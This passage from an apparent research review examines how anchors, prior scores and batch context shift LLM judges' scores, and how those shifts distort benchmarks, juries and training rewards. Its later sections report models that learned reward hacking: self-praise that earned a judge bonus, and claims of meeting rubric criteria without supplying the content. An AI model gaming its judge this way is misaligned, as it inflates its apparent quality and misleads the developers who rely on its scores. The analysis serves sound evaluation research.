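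The researchers counted a question as anchored if the answers changed significantly and by more than a set amount. The share of anchored questions ranged from 22.0% for Qwen3-235B to 60.5% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. With the irrelevant sentences alone, the share was 67.5% for Llama-3.2-1B but only 5.0% for Qwen3-235B and 12.8% for GPT-4o, so a stray number has little effect on the stronger models.

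Even these figures may overstate the pull. The measure for irrelevant sentences ignores the direction of the change, so an answer that moved away from 114 would also count. The experiment also didn't test an irrelevant sentence without a number, so some of the change could come from the odd sentence itself rather than the number in it.

Huang and colleagues then traced the effect inside Llama-3.1-8B, using ten questions on which it had anchored. They ran each question normally and saved the model's internal values at each of its 32 layers. Next they added noise to the key words, which disturbed the answer. Finally they repeated the noisy run with the saved values restored for one word at one layer, and measured how much of the original output came back:

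recovery = D(normal, noisy) − D(normal, restored)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A large recovery means the word's values at that layer matter to the answer.

The anchor value and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and not clearly more than the words that named the subject of the question. The model's own first answer, "Higher" or "Lower", hardly mattered. The researchers conclude that anchoring is a shallow effect that arises in the early layers.

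The tracing may show where the model reads the anchor without showing that the bias is superficial or easy to remove. A word's values can stop mattering in later layers because the model has already passed the information on to the position where it writes the answer. The best remedy tested was telling the model to set its own criteria before answering. This cut Llama-3.1-8B's share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7%, but left Qwen2.5-7B's at about 40%.

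The choice of model also limits what the tracing can explain about grading. Llama-3.1-8B anchored on 38.3% of the higher-or-lower questions, such as one about the water use of avocado farms. But it was the only judge in the prior-score experiment whose scores did not measurably shift when it graded an answer against a rubric with an earlier score in view.

*CBEval* (2024) uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the words of the prompt. In one anchoring prompt, the number 750 received the second-largest share. This confirms that the number affected the output, but a useful hint would also receive a large share. The token-probability probe of GPT-4.1 has a similar limit. It shows that the judge's preferred digit changed, but not which part of the metadata changed it.

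An anchor could also change how a judge weighs the text under review. Huang and colleagues describe the selective accessibility model of human anchoring, in which comparing an answer with a value brings to mind facts that fit that value. Similarly, a prior score of 2.1 might lead a judge to give more weight to an answer's faults. If so, the judge's comments should list more faults after a low prior score. The judges in the prior-score experiment returned a rationale with every score, but Kapetanovic and colleagues do not report how many faults the rationales listed.

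### Position among the items

None of this explains contrast. The best-known theory of contrast in human ratings is Parducci's range-frequency theory (1965), which Xie and Alanwar cite for the finding that people rate items relative to the range they see. The theory combines two habits. People place an item between the lowest and highest they have in mind, and they also try to use each category about equally often, so an item's rank matters as well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rating is

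rating = w·(x − min) / (max − min) + (1 − w)·(rank − 1) / (N − 1)

where x is the item's value, N is the number of items, the lowest item has rank 1, and w is the weight of the range.

The theory can be applied to the relevance batches. Suppose the rubric fixes the ends of the range at 0 and 3. A document worth a 2 then keeps the same place in the range in every batch, and only its rank changes. After four strong documents, the four targets take the bottom four places of eight. After four weak ones, they take the top four. With m opening documents and n targets, the average rank differs by m, so the predicted gap between the two batches is

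gap = −3(1 − w)·m / (m + n − 1)

The table sets this prediction beside the measured gaps, with w = 0.6, a value chosen to fit GPT-4.

| Opening documents + targets | Predicted | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-13B | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | −0.69 | −0.59 | −0.49 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| 4 + 8 | −0.44 | −0.50 | −0.38 | −0.17 | −0.02 |
| 8 + 8 | −0.64 | −0.77 | −0.56 | −0.13 | +0.05 |

The theory correctly predicts that more targets narrow the gap, and that more opening documents widen it again for the GPT models. It wrongly predicts that the gap returns for the LLaMA models in the longest batches. Three points per model are also too few to test a formula with a free weight. A judge that marked documents down for repetition could produce a similar pattern.

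The rank part of the theory also fits the screening experiment by Hida and colleagues, in which Llama-3.3-70B seemed to include a moderate share of every batch.

The theory does little to explain the effect of displayed scores. It does not apply to a prior score shown without an item. For a weak reference answer, it predicts higher marks for every other answer, but three judges gave marks close to the reference's. Sherif and colleagues' results with weights may help explain this, since only anchors well beyond the series pushed ratings away, and a reference marked on a 1-to-5 scale can never lie beyond that scale.

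### A prior score as evidence

Assimilation may not always be a bias, because an earlier score is usually another reader's opinion of similar work, and a careful grader would take it into account.

Suppose a judge's own reading of an answer is 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and a trusted prior score is 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate weights each score by the inverse of its variance. The weights are 1/0.16 = 6.25 and 1/0.64 = 1.5625, so

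estimate = (6.25 × 4.2 + 1.5625 × 3.0) / 7.8125 = 3.96

The standard deviation falls from 0.4 to 0.36, so the judge that uses the prior score is slightly more accurate. With x for the judge's own reading and a for the prior score, the same rule is

estimate = x + k(a − x)

where k, the weight of the prior score, is 0.2 here.

A judge that works this way should move its score toward the prior score by k times the distance between that score and its own reading. Each additional point of prior score should therefore raise its final score by k points. It should ignore the anchor when told that the anchor is irrelevant, because k is then zero.

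GPT-4.1's scores for the relativity summary shifted by about as much as the formula predicts. The slope was 0.267, the average score without metadata was 4.245, and the four prior scores averaged 2.475. The predicted shift is therefore 0.267 × (2.475 − 4.245), or about −0.47, and the measured shift was −0.43. A slope of 0.267 means that GPT-4.1 in effect treated the prior score as having a standard deviation about 1.7 times its own, which is sensible when the marker is unknown.

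The match disappears under a different prompt. When GPT-4.1 had to analyse each criterion first, the slope rose to 0.506, as if the prior score were now as reliable as the model's own reading. More analysis should have made that reading more reliable. With this prompt, the formula predicts a shift of −1.00, but the measured shift was −0.63.

### The two predictions

| Case | Score follows the anchor's value | Judge ignores the anchor when told to |
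|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, relativity summary | Yes, 0.267 points per point | Partly, the slope vanished but the drop remained |
| GPT-4.1, creative-writing answer | Apparently not, though the probe ignored decimals | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1, compliance labels | Yes, toward the assigned label | Mostly, switches fell from 10.18% to 4.29% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o, forecasts | Yes | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B, peer review | Yes, weakly | Not tested |
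| Five open models, batches of science answers | Yes, for other answers' verdicts | No |

The forecasts come from Lou and Sun and fit the first prediction well, because the models gave more weight to hints that were better evidence. In one question, the hints were the lowest and highest price of Tesla's shares on an earlier day, $17.55 apart, and GPT-4's estimates of the next week's price differed by $4.20. When the hints were two players' forecasts of the temperature in Ottawa, 16 degrees apart, its estimates differed by 12.69 degrees. A forecast of the quantity being estimated deserves more weight than a past price, though perhaps not that much more.

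GPT-4o came close to copying the forecasts in its hints. On eight of the 12 questions with such hints, its answers moved by at least 88% of the distance between the two forecasts. That would be reasonable if the players were far better forecasters than the model, but the hints gave no evidence that they were.

Lou and Sun also gave GPT-4 both forecasts at once. On eight questions, GPT-4's answer without the forecasts fell between them, and its answer with both was very close to that. For Ottawa, it answered 68 degrees with neither forecast and 68.53 with both. GPT-4 could have reached these answers by weighing the forecasts as evidence, or by averaging any two numbers it was given.

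The second prediction fails on the forecasts. Lou and Sun told the models that the hint came from an expert and that they should ignore it. For GPT-4o, the effect of the hint grew on nine of the 12 questions and shrank on three. For GPT-4, it grew on five, shrank on six and stayed the same on one. Calling the source an expert in the same sentence may have weakened the instruction to ignore it.

Judges also erred when grading science answers in batches. Xie and Alanwar told them that each answer is graded on its own, but verdicts still changed with the other answers in the batch. This happened about as often as it did with harmful comments, where the prompt had no such instruction. There is little sign that the instruction helped, though the tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't test its effect.

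Preiss and Yang's results pose a different problem for the weighting account. A judge that gives a paper a 3 and then learns that someone else also gave it a 3 should keep its score, since any weighted average of 3 and 3 is 3. Llama-3.1-8B changed about a third of its scores when the other score matched its own, though much of that may be random variation.

Weighing evidence is therefore a fair description of some shifts in some prompts, but it cannot explain shifts that persist when the model is told to ignore the anchor, or a drop in score that is the same size whatever the anchor's value.

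### When using the anchor is still an error

Even a judge that weighed evidence perfectly would make mistakes if the prompt gave it the wrong idea of what the anchor is worth.

The clearest case is a random anchor. Kapetanovic and colleagues presented random prior scores, which averaged about 2, as genuine. If a judge would have scored the work 4.2 on its own and gave each prior score a weight of 0.2, its score would fall by an average of 0.44 points to 3.76, below the pass mark of 4.0. GPT-4.1's scores fell by an average of 0.41 over the 20 tasks. Sensible trust in a false record would produce a drop of roughly that size, and the researchers do not claim that the models knowingly follow random numbers. The score is still wrong, and whoever built the prompt is responsible for the error.

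A genuine score can mislead when it describes an older draft. The worked example treats the prior score of 3.0 as evidence about the answer under review. If that score belongs to the previous version, the judge has to allow for the revision. Suppose revisions raise quality by 0.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The prior score then suggests 3.8 for the new draft, and its variance grows from 0.64 to 1.00. The weighted estimate becomes 4.14 instead of 3.96, so the draft passes instead of failing. If only failed drafts are revised and graded again, the old scores are also likely to be too low, because some drafts failed only because the judge happened to score them too low.

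The third error comes after grading, when a program combines the scores as if they were independent. Suppose it again weights the judge's 3.96 and the prior score of 3.0 by their variances. This counts the prior score twice, which raises its weight from a fifth to a third and gives a result of 3.80. Simple averages of dependent scores lose information in the same way.

### Second markers who see the first mark

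Exam boards and universities also have to choose whether to show a second marker the first mark. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that seeing earlier scores does not always harm human raters and can help them calibrate when individual ratings are noisy. They make this point in one sentence, citing work on predicting how effective people find a message, which is a different task from second marking.

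Seeing the first mark could make a second marker more accurate. For example, if an inexperienced second marker's marks have a standard deviation of 0.8 and an experienced first marker's have a standard deviation of 0.4, the second marker could cut her error from 0.8 to 0.36 by giving the first mark its proper weight of 0.8.

But the board could get the same accuracy by hiding the first mark and combining the two marks itself, as long as it knew roughly how reliable each marker was. It would also keep the gap between the marks, which is its best sign that a script needs a third reading. Showing the first mark makes more sense when it comes with comments, because comments can point out an error the second marker would have missed.

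Asking the second marker to ignore a visible mark is unlikely to work well. Huang and colleagues summarise psychological studies in which neither incentives nor warnings reliably reduced anchoring in people. People also seem to follow hints at least as closely as models do. In the forecasting game that Lou and Sun used, human players' estimates moved by 61% of the distance between the low and high hints, compared with about 45% for GPT-4.

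## What shifted scores do to benchmarks, pass marks and training rewards

How much harm a shifted score does depends on what developers do with it. To see why, write the score as

score = q + b + e

where q is the answer's quality under the rubric, b is the shift caused by everything else in the prompt, and e is random noise. If a developer sends the same prompt twice, e changes and b does not. If she changes the prior score, the reference answer or the neighbouring items, b changes too. Averaging repeated calls therefore reduces e but leaves b where it was.

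Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe judges used in training with an equation of the same form. In their equation, b covers every tendency of the judge that is unrelated to quality, such as favouring long answers. Results calculated from this model are derived from assumed inputs, not measured.

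### The same shift for every candidate

If b is the same for two candidates, it cancels when someone compares them:

(q₁ + b) − (q₂ + b) = q₁ − q₂

A judge that marks every answer 0.41 points too low still ranks them in the same order, except near the ends of the scale. On a scale that stops at 5, an upward shift of 0.4 turns answers worth 4.7 and 4.9 into two 5s, so the ranking no longer separates them. Ties are already common on coarse scales. In Lail and Markham's test, 20.4% of questions ended in a tie when GPT-5.4 gave each response a single whole-number score.

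A pass mark compares the score with a fixed number, so nothing cancels. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the share at or above a pass mark t is

share accepted = Φ((m + b − t) / s)

where Φ gives the proportion of a normal distribution below a given point. The table works this out for a pass mark of 4.0 and a shift of −0.41, the average that Kapetanovic and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1. The means and standard deviations are invented.

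| Mean score | Standard deviation | Accepted without the shift | Accepted with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 0.4 | 69% | 30% |
| 4.2 | 0.8 | 60% | 40% |
| 4.8 | 0.2 | 100% | 97% |
| 3.5 | 0.4 | 11% | 1% |

The same shift lowers the pass rate by 39 percentage points in the first row and by 3 in the third, where few answers are near the pass mark. GPT-4.1's measured pass rate fell by about 14 points, probably because many of its scores were close to 5.

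In a refinement loop, the shift applies only to revised drafts, since a first draft has no earlier score. It works like raising the pass mark for revisions from 4.0 to 4.41. Suppose the loop allows four attempts and every draft, first or revised, comes from the distribution in the first row. The shift then raises the share of tasks that end with no accepted answer from 0.9% to 10.6%. If there were no limit on attempts, the average number needed would rise from 1.4 to 2.0. The developer pays for more revisions, and the model seems unable to fix its own work.

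The loop would also give a misleading measure of whether revision helps. If revision improves answers by 0.3 points, the recorded scores still fall by 0.11 points.

### Shifts that differ between candidates

When b differs between candidates, for example because of their positions in the prompt, it can change their ranking. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had judges choose between two answers in LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, and then swapped the answers' positions. The swap changed 32.0% of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 14.7% of those of the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. In those cases, the effect of position was larger than the difference the judge saw between the answers.

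Grading answers in batches can reverse the order of two systems in a benchmark. Suppose a judge shows contrast, and each answer loses 0.3 points for every point by which its neighbours' average exceeds 3, and gains at the same rate when the average is below 3. System A's answers are worth 3.4 and system B's 3.2. If A's answers share prompts with those of leading systems that average 4.0, A scores 3.1. If B's share prompts with weak answers that average 2.5, B scores 3.35 and ranks above A. This could happen on a leaderboard that adds systems over several months, because each new system is graded with whatever else arrived that week.

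Grading each system's answers in separate batches doesn't solve the problem. With the same contrast, systems worth 3.5 and 3.0 would score 3.35 and 3.0, so the gap would shrink from 0.5 to 0.35. The same degree of assimilation would widen it to 0.65. Randomly mixing all the systems' answers gives every system the same b on average.

Random mixing also keeps the remaining noise small in a large benchmark. If each answer gets its own random shift with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 1,000 answers has a standard error of about 0.01. But if the 25 answers in each batch share one shift, the benchmark has only 40 independent shifts and the standard error rises to about 0.05, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two systems with close scores.

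### Averaging scores that depend on each other

Developers often average several judges' scores to get a more reliable one. How much this helps depends on whether the judges err independently. If k scores each have variance s², and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their sum is ks² + k(k − 1)rs². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean:

variance of the mean = s²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

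Averaging five independent scores reduces the variance to 20% of a single score's, but if the scores correlate with each other at r = 0.6, it falls only to 68%. Adding judges cannot bring this figure below r, so averaging a hundred such judges would still leave just over 60%.

A shared anchor can produce a correlation of 0.6 between judges. Suppose five judges see the same earlier score, and the shift it causes accounts for 60% of the variance in each judge's scores. Averaging their scores leaves all of that 60% and a fifth of the remaining 40%, so the average has 68% of a single judge's variance.

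Judges that see one another's scores lose information in a different way. Suppose five judges score an answer in turn, and each after the first gives the previous judge's score weight w and its own independent reading weight 1 − w. With w = 0.5, the first reading accounts for 39% of the average instead of 20%, and the average has 25% of the variance of a single independent reading, compared with 20% if the judges were fully independent. With w = 0.8, the first reading accounts for 67% of the average, and the variance is 48% of a single reading's. If the first reading is then a full point too low and the other four are accurate, the average is 0.67 points too low.

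The scores in such a chain also lie closer together than independent scores would, so anyone who takes agreement as a sign of reliability will trust them more, even though they are less reliable.

### Juries that make the same mistakes

Judges that can't see each other's scores can still make correlated errors, because models can share blind spots. Yang and colleagues tested this with juries that decide by majority vote. For each jury, they sampled the same model several times on each pair of answers, at a temperature high enough for its verdicts to vary, and measured how correlated the errors were.

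Errors on LLMBar had correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes contain about as much information as 1.04 independent votes.

Larger juries therefore helped little. With one, three and five votes from Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on LLMBar was 0.463, 0.475 and 0.482, a total gain of about eight of the 419 pairs. The gain is probably chance, because this model was right less than half the time, and adding independent votes from such a judge would lower accuracy (to about 0.43 with five).

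Yang and colleagues also compared two ways of predicting a jury's accuracy. A formula that assumes independent errors was off by a median of 0.078 on LLMBar and 0.093 on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons. A formula that includes the measured correlation was off by 0.008 and 0.004. Juries of different models were also less accurate than independence predicts.

In one experiment in the same study, two judges debated each pair of LLMBar answers for up to three rounds and could see each other's reasoning. When Qwen3-4B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 0.243 from the first round to the final verdict, reaching 0.897. GLM-5.1 had scored 0.900 alone, so the two judges together were about as accurate as the stronger one, as would happen if the weaker judge simply adopted the other's verdict. But the software counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and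 didn't record how often this happened, so Yang and colleagues don't attribute the gain to the debate.

Two other studies found that correlated errors are a general problem for panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people. The correlation between judges' errors averaged 0.391, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel agreed with the human majority on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for its best single member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

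All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. On some of these, the judges may have chosen a defensible answer, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) shows how this can produce false conclusions in a benchmark. Ten judges (five open models with two prompts each) compared pairs of responses. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made ten votes equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. The researchers then drew samples of 100 pairs and tested whether one set of responses was significantly better than the other. The result was significant in 79% of samples when they counted all 1,000 votes as separate observations, and in 52% when they counted each pair once. In 28% of samples, only the first test found a significant difference.

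The 28% figure, the highest they report, comes from questions about whether a response stays on topic. On mathematics and precise instruction-following, the two tests disagreed in at most 2% of samples.

Better judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Even so, their majority vote was right on 93.3% of pairs. A mixed panel of 11 frontier and open models had 3.8 effective votes but was right on only 91.5%. Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number of votes measures lost information and does not predict accuracy, which also depends on how good each judge is.

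None of these panel studies measured anchoring, and the judges worked separately in all of the voting experiments. An anchor in a prompt that every judge receives would add to the errors the judges already share.

### Judges that supply the training signal

AI feedback is a score or preference from one model that developers use to train another. It takes three main forms:

- A judge picks the better of two answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This is a preference label.
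- A judge scores an answer against a rubric, and the score serves directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely.
- A judge sends drafts back until they pass, and developers train on the drafts it accepts.

Published set-ups differ in what else the judge sees when it scores a criterion, and some have it judge each criterion separately. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), the judge gets the question, one answer and one criterion, and writes True or False. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) also uses a separate yes-or-no call for every criterion. *Autorubric* used its criterion scores as rewards in a small training run with 402 prompts, which raised the average rubric score on 81 of them from 0.756 to 0.795. It also used those 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, so the gain may be partly due to chance.

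Other judges decide on all the criteria in one response. The judge in *OPD Before RL* (2026), a study of how to prepare a model for rubric rewards, returns a list of true-or-false verdicts, with the earlier verdicts in its context as it writes each new one. The prompt ends with a format example in which the verdicts alternate between true and false. This could influence the judge's own pattern of verdicts, though the study doesn't test that.

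*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a reference answer to the model that writes the rubric, with an instruction to use it only as guidance. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the judge itself a reference alongside the answer under review. The prompt describes the reference as high-quality and says that the other answer "may need improvement", so the judge is told which one is supposed to be better before it reads either.

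Some judges see several candidates at once. *EvoRS* (2026) lists this among the standard reward designs and notes that ranking all the candidates together can make a judge better at telling them apart. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) scores a model's step-by-step solutions by the probability a language model assigns to a given set of correct-or-wrong labels for the steps. It joins several solutions into one sequence, so the model reads the earlier solutions and their candidate labels before it assesses the next. This is close to showing a marker the previous marks. The paper justifies joint scoring by citing work in which models judged more reliably when they saw several items together, but it also reports a failure caused by this arrangement.

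### What a shift does to preference labels

Suppose a judge scores two answers in separate prompts, and the higher score wins. The better answer is truly better by g, and each score has an independent context shift with standard deviation σ. Ignoring other noise, the label is wrong with probability

P(wrong label) = Φ(−g / (σ√2))

For a true gap of 0.3 and σ = 0.3, this is Φ(−0.71), or about 24%. It rises to 41% for a gap of 0.1 and falls below 1% for a gap of a full point. These figures are derived rather than measured, and the real σ varies with the judge and the task.

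Giving both answers the same context helps because any shift they share cancels. Putting both answers into one prompt is slightly different, because each then affects the other's score. If each answer loses c points for every point by which the other exceeds some standard, the measured gap is (1 + c) times the true gap. This contrast makes absolute scores less accurate but comparisons easier, which may partly explain why judges do well when they rank several candidates together.

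The benefit depends on each answer influencing the other's score. If a judge writes one score after the other, the first answer may affect the second score but not the reverse. Suppose the first answer is worth 4.0 and the second 4.3, the standard is 3.0 and c is 0.4. The second answer loses 0.4 points and scores 3.9, so the worse answer wins. Randomising the order spreads this error across both kinds of answer but doesn't correct any individual label.

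Drafts and revisions are the most dangerous pairs. A judge might score a draft with no history in view, then score the revision with the draft's score in the metadata. If the revision is truly 0.3 points better but the metadata lowers its score by 0.41, it appears 0.11 points worse. With the same random shifts as before, about 60% of the labels then favour the draft. A model trained on those labels would learn, on balance, to undo its own improvements. There is no sign that any developer has built such a dataset, but storing scores from a refinement loop and pairing them up later would create one.

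### What a shift does to rubric rewards

A common training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and rewards each one relative to the others. *Many Voices, One Reward* gives the formula, where S is the judge's score, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

advantage of answer i = (Sᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

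If b is the same for every answer in the group, it shifts Sᵢ and μ equally and leaves σ unchanged, so it has no effect on training. This is the main protection that rubric rewards have against anchoring, and it works only if the judge grades the whole group under identical conditions. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which randomly removes some criteria from the reward at each training step, meets this requirement by scoring all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria.

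If b varies within the group, it acts as noise. Suppose the answers' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the context adds independent shifts with the same standard deviation. The group's standard deviation grows to 0.42, so the formula shrinks each real difference to about 71% of its proper size, and the shifts add noise of equal size.

The formula can also turn a small shift into a full-sized reward when a group's answers are equally good. If eight answers have identical true scores and one gets a bonus b from something in its context, that answer's distance from the mean and the group's standard deviation are both proportional to b, so b cancels. The favoured answer's advantage is √7, or about 2.6, whether b is 0.5 points or 0.05, as long as b is much larger than ε.

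Yes-or-no criteria limit this somewhat, because a small shift changes the reward only if it changes a verdict. They also produce many ties. In one training run in *OPD Before RL*, all eight answers to 41.2% of prompts earned full credit, so the rubric could not distinguish between them.

When every answer is compared with one reference and the reward is only a win or a loss, a shift that affects every comparison equally doesn't cancel, because the reward acts like a pass mark. Suppose the model's answers are on average 0.3 points worse than the reference, and the same random shifts apply. Each answer then wins 24% of the time, and in a group of eight there is an 11% chance that none wins. If labels such as "high-quality" widen the gap by another 0.3 points, each answer wins only 8% of the time, and 52% of groups have no winner, so the model learns nothing from them.

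### Rewards for writing the number

The worst case is a shift that the model can produce itself. Suppose that an answer's score rises by β for each point in the mark its author claims, k:

score = q + βk + e

Training makes outputs more likely when they earn more reward than the alternatives, so if β is positive, it favors a higher k as well as a higher q. The model being trained can raise k with one sentence, without learning to write the better answers that a higher q requires.

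Suppose that claiming ten marks adds 0.25 points to the judge's score. An answer that is truly 0.3 points worse than its rival but makes the claim is then only 0.05 points behind on average. With the same random shifts as before, it wins about 45% of comparisons instead of 24%.

In this simple model, the pressure to claim ten marks stops once every answer in a group makes the claim, because the bonus is then the same for all of them and cancels out of the advantage. But nothing pushes the model to drop the claim, so it keeps writing it and its scores stay inflated by the same amount.

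This result is derived, and nobody seems to have measured the quantity directly, since experiments on ratings inside answers have not varied the number alone. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much score anchoring affected the reward in a training run either. Two studies of self-praise come close.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using a reward they had deliberately biased. An ordinary judge scored each answer, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer explicitly praised itself. The researchers recorded both parts of the reward, so they could see when the two diverged. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with it. On a test of instruction-following, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7.

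The model was slow to learn that self-praise earned a bonus. Self-praise rose sharply after about 460 training steps on health questions and 478 on instruction-following, compared with 91 and 116 for particular words that earned a bonus. Wang and colleagues link the delay to the first 60 steps, when answers that praised themselves were less likely than others to be good, so training on quality initially discouraged self-praise. Varying the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 did not change the order in which the model learned to exploit the biases.

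The experiment shows that a model will learn to write whatever a judge overvalues, and that its real performance can fall as a result. It gives little evidence of how strong the pressure from anchoring would be. The researchers count an ordinary score above 0.5 as success, so a bonus of 0.5 is very large. By comparison, the majority claims in Hwang and colleagues' experiment barely changed the judges' scores.

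A benchmark with the same weakness as the training reward can't be relied on to reveal the damage that training does. On Arena-Hard, a general test that uses another model as the judge, the model that learned self-praise while training on instruction-following scored 10.5, and the model trained without the bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge may share the preferences that training had exploited. The damage does sometimes show, since the health-trained model's score on Arena-Hard fell.

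*OPD Before RL* describes a judge bias that nobody planted. The researchers first trained a small model on answers from a larger one that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise its score. They then trained the small model further with rubric rewards on scientific questions, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 steps, the model often claimed to have met the criteria without supplying the content. One answer got full marks for saying that it provided a derivation, while another model's answer that gave the formulas scored lower.

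The researchers took 4,096 of the trained model's answers, used key phrases to pick out 3,082 that made such claims, and had Qwen3-32B grade those again. This time the judge had to ignore the claims and quote evidence for each criterion. The average score over all the answers fell from 0.830 to 0.422, and checking the quotations lowered it to 0.404.

Some of that drop may come from the stricter prompt, which might also have lowered the scores of honest answers. The comparison model's scores hardly changed, but that doesn't rule this out, because only answers containing the suspicious phrases were regraded and that model wrote few such answers. Even so, strictness alone is unlikely to explain a loss of about 0.54 per regraded answer.

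*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites another case, in which models wrote long self-evaluations that misled the judge, and the developers responded by adding criteria against them. The claims in these studies were mostly verbal, so the results are better explained by a judge accepting what an answer says about itself than by one anchoring on a number. This distinction matters less for training than for explaining the judge, because either way the model is rewarded for a sentence that adds nothing to the answer.

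### Whether training averages the shifts away

Over the huge number of scores used in training, shifts average out only if the shift b is random and unrelated to the answer. The expected reward is then q plus a constant, so training pushes in the right direction. If 24% of labels are wrong, the other 76% push the right way, and the net push is 52% of what perfect labels would give. The developer needs more data but should reach a similar result.

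The condition fails when b depends on the answer, for example through a claimed mark or a revision's position after its draft. If 60% of labels favour the draft, more data only reinforces the model's wrong preference.

It also fails when the developer doesn't redraw the context. A preference dataset usually stores each label once, so training repeats a wrong label every time it returns to that pair. A fixed reference answer can favour answers that resemble it at every step of training. *Rubric Dropout* gives some evidence that redrawing helps. Changing the set of rewarded criteria at each step raised a stronger judge's scores for the trained models by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another, and narrowed the gap between that judge and the training judge. But it varied the criteria, not the anchors, and the gap between two judges doesn't show which of their differences the model had been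 exploiting.

Shifted scores also distort selection. If a system scores eight equally good candidates with random shifts that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.3, then keeps the highest, the winner's score is too high by 0.43 on average. A developer who trains on such winners is choosing them by the context in which they were scored.

Finally, averaging over many batches may not remove a shift. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, majority votes over many random batches still differed from the verdicts on single items. A training run that grades answers in batches would therefore converge on the batched verdicts, however many batches it used. This harms the model only where the single-item verdicts are better.
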